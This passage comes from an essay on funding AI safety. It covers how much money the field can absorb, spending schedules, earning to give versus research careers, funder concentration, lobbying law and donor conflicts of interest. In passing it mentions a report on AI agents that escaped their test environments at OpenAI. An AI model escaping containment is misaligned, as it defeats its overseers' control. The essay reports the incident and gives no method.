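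The model also leaves out Coefficient and every other existing funder, although they compete for the same researchers. If their grants took up the whole $920 million in 2028, none of the new money could be used that year, and the backlog would grow faster than Chuzeville expects.

His later figures look too optimistic. The field would have to increase what it can use by an average of 49% a year to get from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. Its technical staff has been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, the 600 technical staff in 2025 would become about 2,800 by 2033, and employing them at $414,000 each would cost $1.1 billion. The other $5.7 billion of his 2033 figure would have to pay for policy work, computing, AI agents and higher salaries.

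### What happened when Congress doubled a research budget

The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had a similar surge in funding. Congress raised its budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, then mostly let it grow more slowly than inflation. Ten years later the budget bought over a fifth less research than at its peak.

Universities had hired staff and built laboratories as if the growth would continue. Many people who trained during the boom applied for their first grants after it ended. The National Institutes of Health funded about 30% of applications for research projects in 2003 but only about 20% in 2006, even though its budget was still twice its 1998 level. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), Bruce Alberts and three other senior scientists blamed such problems on the mistaken belief that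 rapid growth would never end.

Chuzeville's model ends in much the same way. By 2035 the field can use more than twice as much money as donors provide, so thousands of people will have trained for jobs that nobody can pay for. If donors had kept the $20 billion backlog, it could cover the $8 billion annual shortfall for two and a half years while the field stopped growing.

A surge can also raise pay without producing much more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that a significant part of any increase in US government research spending went to higher pay for existing scientists, because most research spending goes on salaries and it takes years to train more scientists. He estimated that studies which ignored this had overstated the benefits of the spending by 30% to 50%.

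If donors double their spending on safety researchers and salaries rise by 20% as a result, they can employ 67% more people instead of twice as many. The increase may be larger in AI safety, because higher salaries can attract researchers from AI companies and universities. It may also be smaller, since the few people who can lead a team are the hardest to replace and will get the largest raises.

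### MacKenzie Scott's large gifts

Charities outside research have often coped well with sudden wealth. Since 2020, MacKenzie Scott has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 nonprofits. Her typical gift is about $5 million, which recipients may spend however they like. Many foundations expected recipients to expand too fast and then face a crisis when the money ran out.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies donors, followed recipients for three years. Its last report, *Breaking the Mold* (2025), found that few had faced such a crisis or expected to. Around nine in ten said the gift had improved their long-term finances.

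The recipients were judging themselves, and any that hoped for another gift had good reason to sound pleased. Scott's advisers had also chosen organisations with a good record. A food bank can hire drivers and rent a warehouse in almost any city, whereas a safety institute may have to wait years for another experienced supervisor. Still, a large gift does less damage when the recipient does not have to use it quickly, and these recipients could put some of the money into reserves and spend it over several years.

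### Spend now or save?

A donor with more money than the field can use has to decide how fast to spend it. If investments grow at a rate r after inflation, a fund that wants to spend the same amount every year for n years can spend this share of its starting capital each year:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A donor who earns a 5% return and wants to spend a fund down in equal yearly amounts can spend about 8% of the starting sum each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. Karnofsky used these two periods to plan Open Philanthropy's spending in 2023. A donor who expected the most important research to happen within three years would spend 37% a year.

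The right choice depends on when advanced AI arrives and on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. Suppose a donor has $3 billion, and research helps only if it is finished before advanced AI arrives. In the table's first case, each $1 billion produces one unit of research. In the second case, spending four times as much in a year produces only twice as much research, because institutes run short of good people.

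| | Spend over 3 years | Spend over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $1.10B | $0.24B |
| **Every dollar is equally useful** | | |
| Research if AI arrives after 3 years | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Research if AI arrives after 20 years | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| **Four times the money gives twice the research** | | |
| Research if AI arrives after 3 years | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Research if AI arrives after 20 years | 3.1 | 9.8 |

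If every dollar is equally useful, the donor should spend quickly when the chance of the early date is above 37%. If each extra dollar is less useful than the last, that chance has to be above 80%. Two donors who agree about AI can therefore disagree about how quickly to spend because one of them thinks the field is already close to the limit of what it can absorb.

The calculation leaves out a good reason to spend early, which is that research done now can show later researchers which ideas work, and someone trained now can train others. Jeff Kaufman, who works at SecureBio, planned in December 2025 to give sooner because of Anthropic's expected listing, according to Transformer. Like Coefficient, he reasoned that a dollar is worth more to charities before a wave of new donations than after it. Large funders can apply the same logic by lowering their funding bar before the new money arrives.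 Otherwise they will turn down projects in 2026 that other donors would fund in 2028, by which time the founders may have taken other jobs.

### Staging grants and building capacity

Donors can also promise money now and release it in stages, as Coefficient did with the conditional part of Resolution's grant. But if the condition is a hiring target, the institute has a reason to hire people it would otherwise reject. A better condition might be that outside researchers find the first year's work useful, although checking this would take time, which grantmakers are short of.

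Another option is to pay first for whatever limits growth. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months preparing for donations from AI fortunes. Recipients need phones, which cost about $15 each, so the charity raised money to build a phone supply chain, according to KSL. If the donations never arrive, the supply chain will be larger than it needs.

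A safety institute can grow only as fast as it finds people who can supervise research, and they take a long time to train or recruit. An institute that started with 10 staff and grew by 60% a year would have 41 after three years and about 1,100 after ten. Funding that growth makes sense for a donor who expects advanced AI in the 2040s, but a donor who expects it by 2029 would get more from buying computing power for existing teams or paying a whole team to leave an AI company together.

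Few donors are sure of either date. They could give existing teams as much as those teams can use well now, spend a smaller amount on training supervisors, and save the rest. The savings would be useful in later years if AI takes longer than expected. If it arrives early, donors will regret having saved so much, but the field could not have used most of that money well anyway.

### What if AI shares crash?

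Much of the money that donors might save is in AI shares. If Anthropic's share price fell by 70%, the founders' pledges would be worth about $34 billion and the Public Benefit Fund about $23 billion. If the fall came before spring 2027, many employees could not sell in time.

Other funders would lose money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit, according to KSL. Earned income would probably fall too, because AI companies would have less to spend on outside evaluators. The head of one animal charity told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder, but having several funders gives little protection if they all own AI shares.

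After such a crash, pledges worth $34 billion would still provide about $1.6 billion a year for AI safety at the rate in Chuzeville's model, more than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. This assumes the founders keep their promises after losing most of their wealth. Grantees would also be safer than in 2022 in one respect, because a fall in the share price does not let anyone demand past grants back.

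The worst losses would come from commitments institutes had made in anticipation of more money. An institute that hired 50 people in 2027 because it expected to grow to 200 would have long leases and a large payroll. Its donors would be raising their bar for grants, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX, and the people it laid off would be looking for work while other institutes were also cutting staff.

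One argument for keeping some AI shares despite this is that they will probably be worth most if AI advances very quickly, which is also when safety research will be most urgent. If AI disappoints and the shares crash, the field will have less money but more time. This argument works for money a donor has not yet promised, but not for money needed to pay researchers' salaries, which are due every month whatever the share price.

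Donors can keep their grants from depending on the share price by selling enough shares to cover their promises before they make them. A fund that commits $1 billion a year for three years needs about $3 billion in safe assets, less than 3% of the founders' pledges at the listing price. Grantees can also protect themselves by keeping several months' spending in reserve and staying in their current jobs until the first payment arrives.

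## Is it better to earn and donate or to do the research?

Someone who could do safety research can often earn more in another job and donate the difference. In the early 2010s, when money was scarce, some effective altruists thought many graduates would do more good that way. For AI safety today, the better choice depends mostly on how soon an institute could use the money and who else would take the research job.

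### The original case for earning to give

People were earning to give before the practice had that name. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told people to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile management to support Karl Marx, according to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*. *History of "Earning to Give"* traces the modern version to a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik, though the philosopher Peter Unger pointed out in 1996 that a law professor could move to a corporate firm and give away much of the higher pay.

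The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, set out the argument in most detail in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate named Sophie who can earn $50,000 a year at a charity or $150,000 elsewhere. If she takes the better-paid job and donates $100,000 of it, she lives on the same amount and pays for two charity workers. She can also give to the best charity she knows of and switch when the evidence changes, whereas a charity that would hire her might be only average.

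MacAskill's last argument is about replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same job. If Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity doctor and the next applicant would save nine, she saves only one extra life a week by taking the job. Someone else would also take the high-paying job if she turned it down, but that person would probably keep the money. MacAskill made the same point to law students in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Which field of law should you go into* (2013). If someone trained in CPR is already helping a woman who has had a heart attack, you make no difference by taking over.

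He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as effective as the one she would have joined, and that half of the good she would have done there would happen without her. On these guesses, donating would do 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good as working for the less effective charity.

Most of that advantage disappears in AI safety. A researcher with an offer from a good institute would probably donate to a similar one, which removes the factor of ten and reduces the 40 to 4. Employing a researcher costs an institute about 1.7 times the salary, which reduces the 4 to 2.3. If the institute can use only half of the money now, the figure falls to about 1.2, so donating and working there are nearly equal.

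Carl Shulman, who directed careers research at 80,000 Hours in early 2012, wrote a post on how do-gooders can gain more from risky careers. The usual reasoning is that a second million dollars improves your own life much less than the first, but can do about as much good as the first if you donate it. An altruist should therefore be more willing than other people to gamble on a startup. This reasoning is weaker in a field that cannot use all its money, because the second million may go unspent for years.

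### Comparing a gift with a job

Christiano (2013) described the natural way to compare the two options. You estimate what an extra dollar does for a project, what an extra worker does, and how much you could earn. Let 1 stand for the research that a typical researcher at an institute does in a year. A year's donations then add:

(gift ÷ cost of a researcher) × share the institute can use now

Direct work, which here means taking the research job yourself, adds:

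your output − your replacement's output

Suppose you could give $150,000 a year to an institute that spends $250,000 on each researcher. Your gift would pay for 0.6 of a researcher. Suppose also that if you took a job there instead, you would do as much as a typical researcher, and the person you displaced would have done 60% as much. Taking the job would then add the work of 0.4 of a researcher, so donating looks better. But if the institute can use only half of your gift this year, the gift adds only 0.3 of a researcher, and taking the job is better. The two options are equal when the institute can use two thirds of the money.

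The cost of a researcher matters just as much. At the $414,000 estimated earlier for a technical researcher, a $150,000 donation funds only 0.36 of one, so direct work is better even if the institute can spend every dollar at once. You would have to give about $166,000 a year to match direct work, or $331,000 if the institute could use only half the money.

The usable share is hard to estimate because it applies to your extra money, not to the institute's whole budget. An institute with large reserves and no free supervisors may be spending most of its income, yet do no more this year if you give it $150,000, so the usable share of your gift would be zero. It may be more realistic to treat "half" as the chance that you pick an institute that could use your gift to hire someone.

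If an institute cannot use the second half of your $150,000 until next year, you still pay for 0.6 of a researcher in total. In a survey published in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017), the median organisation valued $100 now the same as $114 a year later. At that rate, the delay reduces the value of your gift to 0.56 of a researcher, which again makes donating better than doing the research.

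In this example, direct work is better only if the year's delay removes more than two thirds of the delayed money's value. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive within a year might believe that. The delay could also last much longer. In Chuzeville's model of the coming donations, money starts piling up in 2028 and the field does not catch up with new donations until 2033.

### Who would do the job otherwise?

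Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* comes closest to measuring replaceability. It asked leaders of effective altruist organisations how much money would compensate them for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and for leaving the job empty. The average answers were $88,737 and $272,222 for a junior job, and $455,278 and $1,450,000 for a senior one. The second choice would therefore provide about two thirds of the first choice's value in both cases, close to the 0.6 in the example.

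Only 25 people took the survey. They had 30 minutes and found these questions difficult, and many worked on building the effective altruism movement rather than on AI research. Their median value for a second-choice junior hire was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring one. Some organisations might therefore leave the job empty if you turned it down.

The best applicant for a job can be hard to replace even when many people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019) simulated random pools of applicants and compared the best with the second best. When ability was normally distributed, like height, the gap between them shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as more people applied. When ability was log-normally distributed, with a few people far better than the rest, the gap kept growing.

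A log-normally distributed value is e raised to the power of a normally distributed one. If the top two candidates are 0.3 apart on the normal scale, the runner-up does e^−0.3, or 74%, as much work as the best candidate. The missing 26% is about a quarter of a researcher's work if the best candidate is typical, but 2.6 researchers' work if the best candidate does as much as ten typical researchers. Few people could donate enough to make up for that larger loss.

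In the same model, however, an institute that hires ten people at once can easily replace the last person hired, because the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. 80,000 Hours was unsure which distribution real jobs follow. It suspected a log-normal one for difficult creative work such as research, but noted that evidence from some complex jobs, such as medicine, looks closer to normal. Employers also misjudge candidates, which narrows the real gap between their first and second choices.

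The table applies the formulas to four invented people, assuming that a researcher costs $414,000 and that institutes can use half of any gift now.

| Person | Yearly gift | Donating adds | Own output | Replacement's output | Direct work adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who needs a supervisor | $20,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Typical researcher | $150,000 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
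| Experienced research leader | $500,000 | 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Trader whom no institute would hire | $1,000,000 | 1.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The beginner achieves little either way, because mentors are scarce and another applicant would otherwise take the place. One applicant wrote in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'* that each of the roughly 25 jobs they had applied for attracted hundreds of people. The research leader's advantage is probably larger than the table suggests, since each additional supervisor lets an institute use more of everyone's donations.

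Even a researcher whose job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good can add something by taking it, because the other person is then free to do something else, perhaps at another safety institute. If the person displaced by a typical researcher does 0.3 of a researcher's work elsewhere, direct work adds 0.7 instead of 0.4. In contrast, if a donation pays an institute to hire someone from another safety group, the field gains less than the institute does.

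*Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* points out that only about 1% of Americans earn $500,000 a year, and that people who could do so usually have strong transferable skills. They may do more good by working at a charity than by paying for two or three average charity workers. Some people, though, are much better at finance than at anything else. As GiveWell has noted, people's talents differ while their dollars are interchangeable, so two people who agree about causes may rightly choose different jobs.

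80,000 Hours recommends asking an organisation directly. If you could give $30,000 a year, you can ask its director whether they would prefer the money or you. The answer is a better guide than any formula if it is frank, but many people would find it hard to tell an applicant that they would rather have the money.

### Harm and fading motives

MacAskill also defended taking some controversial jobs. He argued that if Sophie refuses a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide, so she does little harm by accepting and can donate her pay. In reply, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre cited a Wall Street veteran's view of mortgage securitisation, the repackaging of home loans that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. He thought the people involved would have to donate more than they had ever made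 to undo the harm.

The argument that someone else would do a harmful job anyway is a weaker excuse for taking it than it seems. A person who can get a very well-paid job would presumably do it better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the job is harmful. Sam Bankman-Fried is the extreme case. 80,000 Hours had promoted him as an example of earning to give before his fraud at FTX came to light. The organization now advises against taking a harmful job in order to donate, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm.

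Another worry is that donors will stop donating. Someone who spends years among rich colleagues may start to want what they have, or may burn out in a job they took only for the money. MacAskill suggested announcing the plan publicly, joining other donors or even signing a legally binding deed. He also thought people could try a lucrative job for a year or two and move to a charity if it went badly. 80,000 Hours was very worried about this at first, but says it has seen many people keep their promises over ten years.

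Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, and his wife Julia Wise donated about $2 million over 13 years. In 80,000 Hours' example, he earned $250,000 at Google and gave away half, enough to pay nearly two charity directors at $65,000 each. He left Google in 2022 to work on detecting new pandemics in wastewater. The couple now donate much less and expect to do most of their good through their work.

### How the advice changed

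In 2012 hardly anyone in effective altruism had money. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd, a co-founder, recalls that the organisation's salaries started at around £15,000 a year. A donor with $100,000 could have paid several such salaries.

80,000 Hours was recommending by July 2015 that only a small proportion of people earn to give in the long term. Its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* went further that November. It called a cause "talent constrained" if an extra paid worker with the right skills would achieve much more than extra funding equal to their salary. AI safety was one of its examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million to fund the remaining good proposals, while other wealthy donors could not find enough researchers to support. 80,000 Hours argued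 that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

80,000 Hours then asked the leaders of effective altruist organisations to put a monetary value on their staff. The table includes the 2024 survey for comparison, although its question was different.

| Survey | What the money would compensate for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
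| Early 2017 | Not having hired the last person (median) | $307,000 for any hire | $307,000 for any hire |
| August 2017 | Losing a recent hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1.0M |
| June 2018 | The same | $450,000 | $3.0M |
| 2024 | Hiring the second choice (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

The early 2017 figure comes from 12 answers, which averaged $505,000. 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) concluded that earning to give was the better choice for anyone whose donations would total over $500,000 in the time they might have spent on the staff of such an organisation, which it took to be a few years. The 2018 figure for junior staff gives a lower threshold of $150,000 for each of the three years, the same as the gift in the example above.

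The leaders also thought people were harder to find than money. In August 2017 they estimated that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of good applicants would let them do 49% more. These figures give more weight to larger organisations. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), they rated their shortage of talent at 2.8 out of 4 and their shortage of money at 1.5. They reported a similar imbalance in 2019.

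These organisations said their staff were worth a lot of money, yet they were hiring slowly and rejecting people who looked qualified. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on*, a 2019 follow-up, raised the possibility that the answers were simply wrong. But leaders had also been asked about people they had already chosen and trained, on the assumption that nobody else could employ them for three years, so the next applicant would be worth less. Leaders might also have given lower figures if the money had come from their existing budgets instead of from donations they did not yet have.

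80,000 Hours eventually told readers not to base career decisions on the precise numbers. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, it took part of the blame for the confusion and said that fields lack specific skills, not talent in general. Leaders in 2018 most wanted people who could manage, run operations or do broad research, and only two wanted more philosophers.

The advice also had to change with the supply of money. 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (May 2022) described a growing group of rich donors, including at least one billionaire besides Bankman-Fried who was earning to give. FTX collapsed six months later. Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that it would raise its funding bar, though it still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund estimated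 that it was about $450,000 a month short, so a gift of $150,000 would have covered a third of one month's shortfall. Many people had planned careers around money that no longer existed, and donors became more useful again.

Organisations at the 2024 forum thought they could spend another $86 million in a year before the extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as what they were already doing. Since then the donations have moved towards AI, and 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would shift its focus to helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence, which it thought companies might plausibly build by 2030.

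In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety* (November 2026), Rodriguez asked 80,000 Hours' audience to spend 2027 working on AI safety and to apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months. She argues that many safety organisations cannot find the right people and that "serious money" is available for good projects. She discloses that Coefficient is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also supports some of the groups she recommends.

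Her deadline makes the time it takes to change jobs important. Claire Zabel, who leads some of Coefficient's grantmaking, points out that a person with one year left who needs three months to switch will have only nine useful months. That lowers the figure for direct work in the first example from 0.4 to 0.3, the same as for the donation when the institute can use half of it. A donor who already has the money can give it in January, although the institute still has to find someone to hire.

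Rodriguez admits that people may apply and hear nothing, and that many drop out when they see how much they have to learn. Her appeal is most convincing for people with experience that institutes lack, such as managers. If it mostly attracts beginners, more people will compete for the same number of mentors. An engineer who gives up a large donation in 2027 and spends the year on rejected applications would have done more good by keeping their job and donating.

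### Working at an AI company

A job at an AI company combines both options and adds a risk of harm. Employees can earn enough to make large donations, and some do safety research, but their employer is also building the technology they are worried about.

Safety institutes have started to compete on salary. The company figures in the table are estimates from around 2023, taken from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, so they are probably too low for 2026. None of the figures includes shares.

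| Employer | Yearly salary | Who earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | $200,000 | Median employee, estimated |
| OpenAI | $290,000 | Median employee, estimated |
| Anthropic | $360,000 | Median employee, estimated |
| Redwood Research | $242,000 | One researcher in 2024, scaled up to a full year |
| Resolution | $236,000–$930,000 | Philosophy researchers, advertised in 2026 |

Someone who chose Anthropic over Redwood at these salaries could donate the extra $118,000 and live on what Redwood would have paid. The donation would fund 0.29 of a researcher, less than the 0.4 that a typical researcher adds by taking the institute's job. The case for earning to donate is therefore fairly weak for someone who has only a salary to give.

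Shares can make the case for earning and donating much stronger, especially because Anthropic matches up to three shares for each one donated. If a new employee donated $200,000 worth of shares a year and got the full match, the total of $800,000 would pay for 1.9 researchers. New recruits may not get the full match, though.

But MacAskill assumed that the person who took the job instead would donate very little, whereas about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching programme. If there is a 50% chance that the replacement would have made the same gift, the employee adds about 0.97 of a researcher. In Chuzeville's model, the field uses only 13% of the available money in 2028, which would reduce the employee's contribution to 0.13 of a researcher in the first year. Direct work is then better if advanced AI arrives soon, while donating is better if institutes eventually spend the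 money well. The donation would also shrink if the shares lost value.

Not every organization accepts money earned at an AI company. METR's donation rules prevent an engineer at such a company from donating out of their salary, so a dentist with $10,000 to give can do more to fund METR than the engineer can with $100,000.

An employee's work may matter more than their donations. Safety researchers at a company can study models before release, as Chen and colleagues did with an unfinished version of Claude. Zabel thinks what employees say inside a company may be more important than anything else they do there. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading companies agreed to pace the development of advanced AI, some employees began organising to hold them to the agreement. Astral Codex Ten mentions a new cross-company group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and an attempt to form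 a union focused on safety.

On the other side, Tomasik warns in *Why activists should consider making lots of money* that jobs which speed up AI may significantly detract from the good done by donations. Safety work that also improves the product can have the same effect. An employee whose wealth depends on the share price also has a strong incentive to believe that the company is behaving responsibly. This may be a bigger problem than a growing taste for expensive cars, because an employee who keeps donating generously could still become less willing to criticise the company or resign.

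Much of the disagreement is about whether the company makes things better or worse. Someone who thinks a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer can count even ordinary engineering there as a benefit. Someone who thinks every leading company is making a catastrophe more likely has to subtract the employee's contribution to that risk, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

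Even with this question unsettled, the type of job matters. A safety researcher with real influence over what an AI company releases has a much better case for working there than an engineer who makes its models more capable and donates 10% of their salary. Someone considering the engineering job mainly for the donations could look for similar pay at a firm that does not build advanced AI. That would avoid most of the harm, but they would give up the AI company's shares and donation matching.

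### When a small gift still matters

Small donors can do the most where large funders cannot or will not give. Legal limits keep institutional money away from election candidates and some partisan groups. Some think tanks outside the US also avoid relying on an American foundation, because officials might suspect the foundation of controlling their advice. A donor in the same country can give them £5,000 without raising that suspicion.

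A small donor may also know more about a researcher than a large funder does. Coefficient's staff have little time to assess someone who needs $5,000 to finish an experiment, but former colleagues already know whether that person is honest and good at the work. BlueDot's early rapid grants averaged about $650, so even small gifts can pay for something useful.

A $10,000 gift to an institute that has just received $100 million from Coefficient will probably change nothing this year, unless the institute wants to depend less on its main funder. It would need a great many gifts of this size to do that, but the money would still be there if the funder left.

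Donating doesn't require a change of career. *Earning to Give Transcript* points out that people can give 5%, 20% or 50% of their income, or half of every raise, and adjust the amount when their circumstances change. This suits people with children and a mortgage, who may not want to rely on a short grant for their income.

### Saving first and doing the research later

A well-paid worker can also save money and live on it while doing research. Suppose an engineer can spare $150,000 of pay a year. If the engineer donates it and deducts the whole gift from taxable income, it funds 0.36 of a researcher at an institute. If the engineer saves it instead, $97,500 is left after 35% tax. That would last almost two years at the $50,000 a year on which Joseph Bloom did his independent research.

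Self-funded research also avoids both problems in the formula, because the engineer does not have to wait for an institute that can hire and takes no job from anyone else. Even if people working alone get only half as much done, each year of saving pays for nearly one researcher's annual output. Computing costs could quickly change this, since $97,500 would last 41 days if the engineer used AI agents at the same rate as OpenAI's median researcher.

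The disadvantage is that the engineer has to work for a year before starting the research, so the plan makes little sense for someone who agrees with Rodriguez about 2027, unless they already have savings. It also works better for someone who already knows how to choose a research question, because a beginner without a supervisor could spend two years on a bad one.

Years spent earning can be useful preparation for research if the job teaches the right skills. *Earning to Give Transcript* calls this "earning to learn" and suggests caring somewhat less about pay and more about how the job will help you grow. An engineer who spends two years training large models at an ordinary software company could later run experiments that a trader with twice the savings could not. With six months' expenses saved, the engineer could also accept a grant-funded job at an institute and stay if the grant were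 renewed late.

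## What does each source of money prevent an institution from doing?

Unlike a researcher who lives on savings, an institute usually has at least one donor to please, and that donor's opinions, legal status and investments affect what the institute can do.

### When one donor provides most of the money

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures makes grants on Coefficient's advice. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures.

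That share has not clearly fallen. Coefficient accounts for about 70% of what the main funders gave in 2025 and 56% of what they expect to give in 2026, but the drop depends on weak guesses for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Without those guesses, Coefficient's 2026 share would be 84%. Good Ventures' share is somewhat lower than Coefficient's because Coefficient also advises other donors.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Four equal funders would score 4. The AI safety funders score 2.0 for 2025 and 2.7 for 2026, so the field is about as concentrated as if it had two or three equal funders.

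Todd listed what Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and rationalist groups such as MIRI and the discussion site LessWrong. Probably more than 20 think tanks outside the US also went without its money because they were wary of relying on an American funder. Todd guessed that groups like these had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants did.

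The fund planned to give out $5 million to $15 million in that round. It gave out more than $19 million and still could not fill all the gaps. MIRI held its public fundraiser at the end of the year. Some of the excluded work later regained funding. Todd had said that most agent foundations research, MIRI's old speciality, fell below Good Ventures' bar. But in 2026 Coefficient's grant to Resolution began paying for a team that includes three former MIRI researchers, who still depended on the same funder.

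One reader told Todd that his article had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate quickly. If the AI safety field tries to depend less on one technology fortune, it may therefore end up depending on others.

### What the law allows

US law treats political work differently depending on who pays for it. Lobbying here means trying to influence particular legislation. A balanced study of a bill usually does not count, and neither does advising an agency on how to test models. A research institute can therefore do most of its work with money from any of the sources below.

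| Source | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, such as Good Ventures | Cannot earmark grants for it | Cannot fund campaigns |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | Cannot support or oppose candidates |
| 501(c)(4) group | Unlimited | Can take part if this is not its main activity |
| Individual American | Unlimited | Up to $7,000 per federal candidate, and any amount to independent groups |
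| US government grant | Cannot pay for it | Cannot pay for it |

A public charity can choose a lobbying limit based on its yearly spending. It may use 20% of the first $500,000 for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A think tank that spends $2 million can spend $250,000 on lobbying. Redwood's latest grant gives it about $35 million a year, but it could spend only $1 million of that, or less than 3%, on lobbying.

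The Byrd Amendment bans lobbying with federal money. In 2025 President Trump told officials to investigate whether grantees were breaking it, according to Mondaq's *Government Scrutiny Of Nonprofits Intensifies*. A think tank with both government and private money has to keep accounts that show which one paid for a meeting with a senator.

Under the $7,000 cap, a candidate gains more from 100 small donors than from one billionaire, at least in direct contributions. Foreign donors cannot give to American candidates, which rules out Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit.

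### Is research rich and advocacy poor?

Some people in the field argue that research charities now have plenty of money while lobbying groups are still short of it, and that individual donors should switch to the latter. Foundations can do little to fund lobbying, and many rich donors do not want their names on a political campaign. Elections and votes in Congress also have fixed dates, so a donation in 2028 cannot affect a law passed in 2027.

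Tax widens the gap. A donor who pays 35% tax can give $100,000 to a charity at a personal cost of $65,000, because the gift is deductible. A 501(c)(4) group would get only $65,000 for the same personal cost.

The main reply is that advocacy can easily backfire. Grantmakers have regretted paying for campaigns that caused a political backlash, and a clumsy campaign could turn a whole party against AI safety. Advocates also need evidence from researchers, for example when a senator asks how often AI agents escape their test environments.

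Advocacy does have some rich backers. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, reports that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a 501(c)(4) group that provides most of the money for a political committee, the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Leading the Future, a super PAC, is on the other side. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, describe Leading the Future as affiliated with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They link it to several fake accounts that attacked its opponents with lewd memes.

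The shortage is therefore mostly of political money that does not come from AI companies. A group that wants stricter safety tests might be able to use Anthropic's money, but one that wants to stop Anthropic from building superintelligence could hardly rely on it.

### Evaluators paid from AI fortunes

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. Redwood has received grants from both funders, and in August 2026 it published a 91-page report with METR on the escaped agents of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A critic could suspect Redwood of being too hard on OpenAI, or too gentle on Anthropic if it ever investigates that company. The Stanford Review closely examined the ties between donors and the report's writers but described no case of a donor changing what the writers found.

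Donors can influence research just by choosing whom to fund. Someone who got rich at Anthropic probably believes that a careful company can make very powerful AI safe, given enough technical research. That person may sincerely fund researchers who want to work alongside the companies and reject groups that want to shut the companies down. The field would gradually fill with people who share the donor's view, even if nobody censored a report. The critics who worry most about this think that safe superintelligence may be impossible, and that well-funded research will reassure the public while the companies race ahead.

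*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what investors think those companies are worth. This would give an evaluator a financial reason to avoid findings that might lower the companies' share prices.

For a single institute, this incentive is small. Suppose a damning report takes 1% off Anthropic's share price. The founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the listing, would lose about $1.1 billion. If the founders give 4.7% of their money to AI safety each year, as Chuzeville's model assumes, the whole field would lose about $53 million a year. An institute that normally gets 3% of the field's grants would lose $1.6 million of that. That would hurt, but an institute that gets 80% of its budget from one donor risks far more by annoying that donor.

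Defenders of this money point out that the companies are not the donors. An employee who has given shares to a charity cannot take them back, and may have left the company on bad terms. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and has since pledged to donate his equity, as Zvi reports. If he gave the shares to Anthropic's critics and they kept them, the critics' budgets would also depend on Anthropic's share price.

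### Grantees who criticised their donors' company

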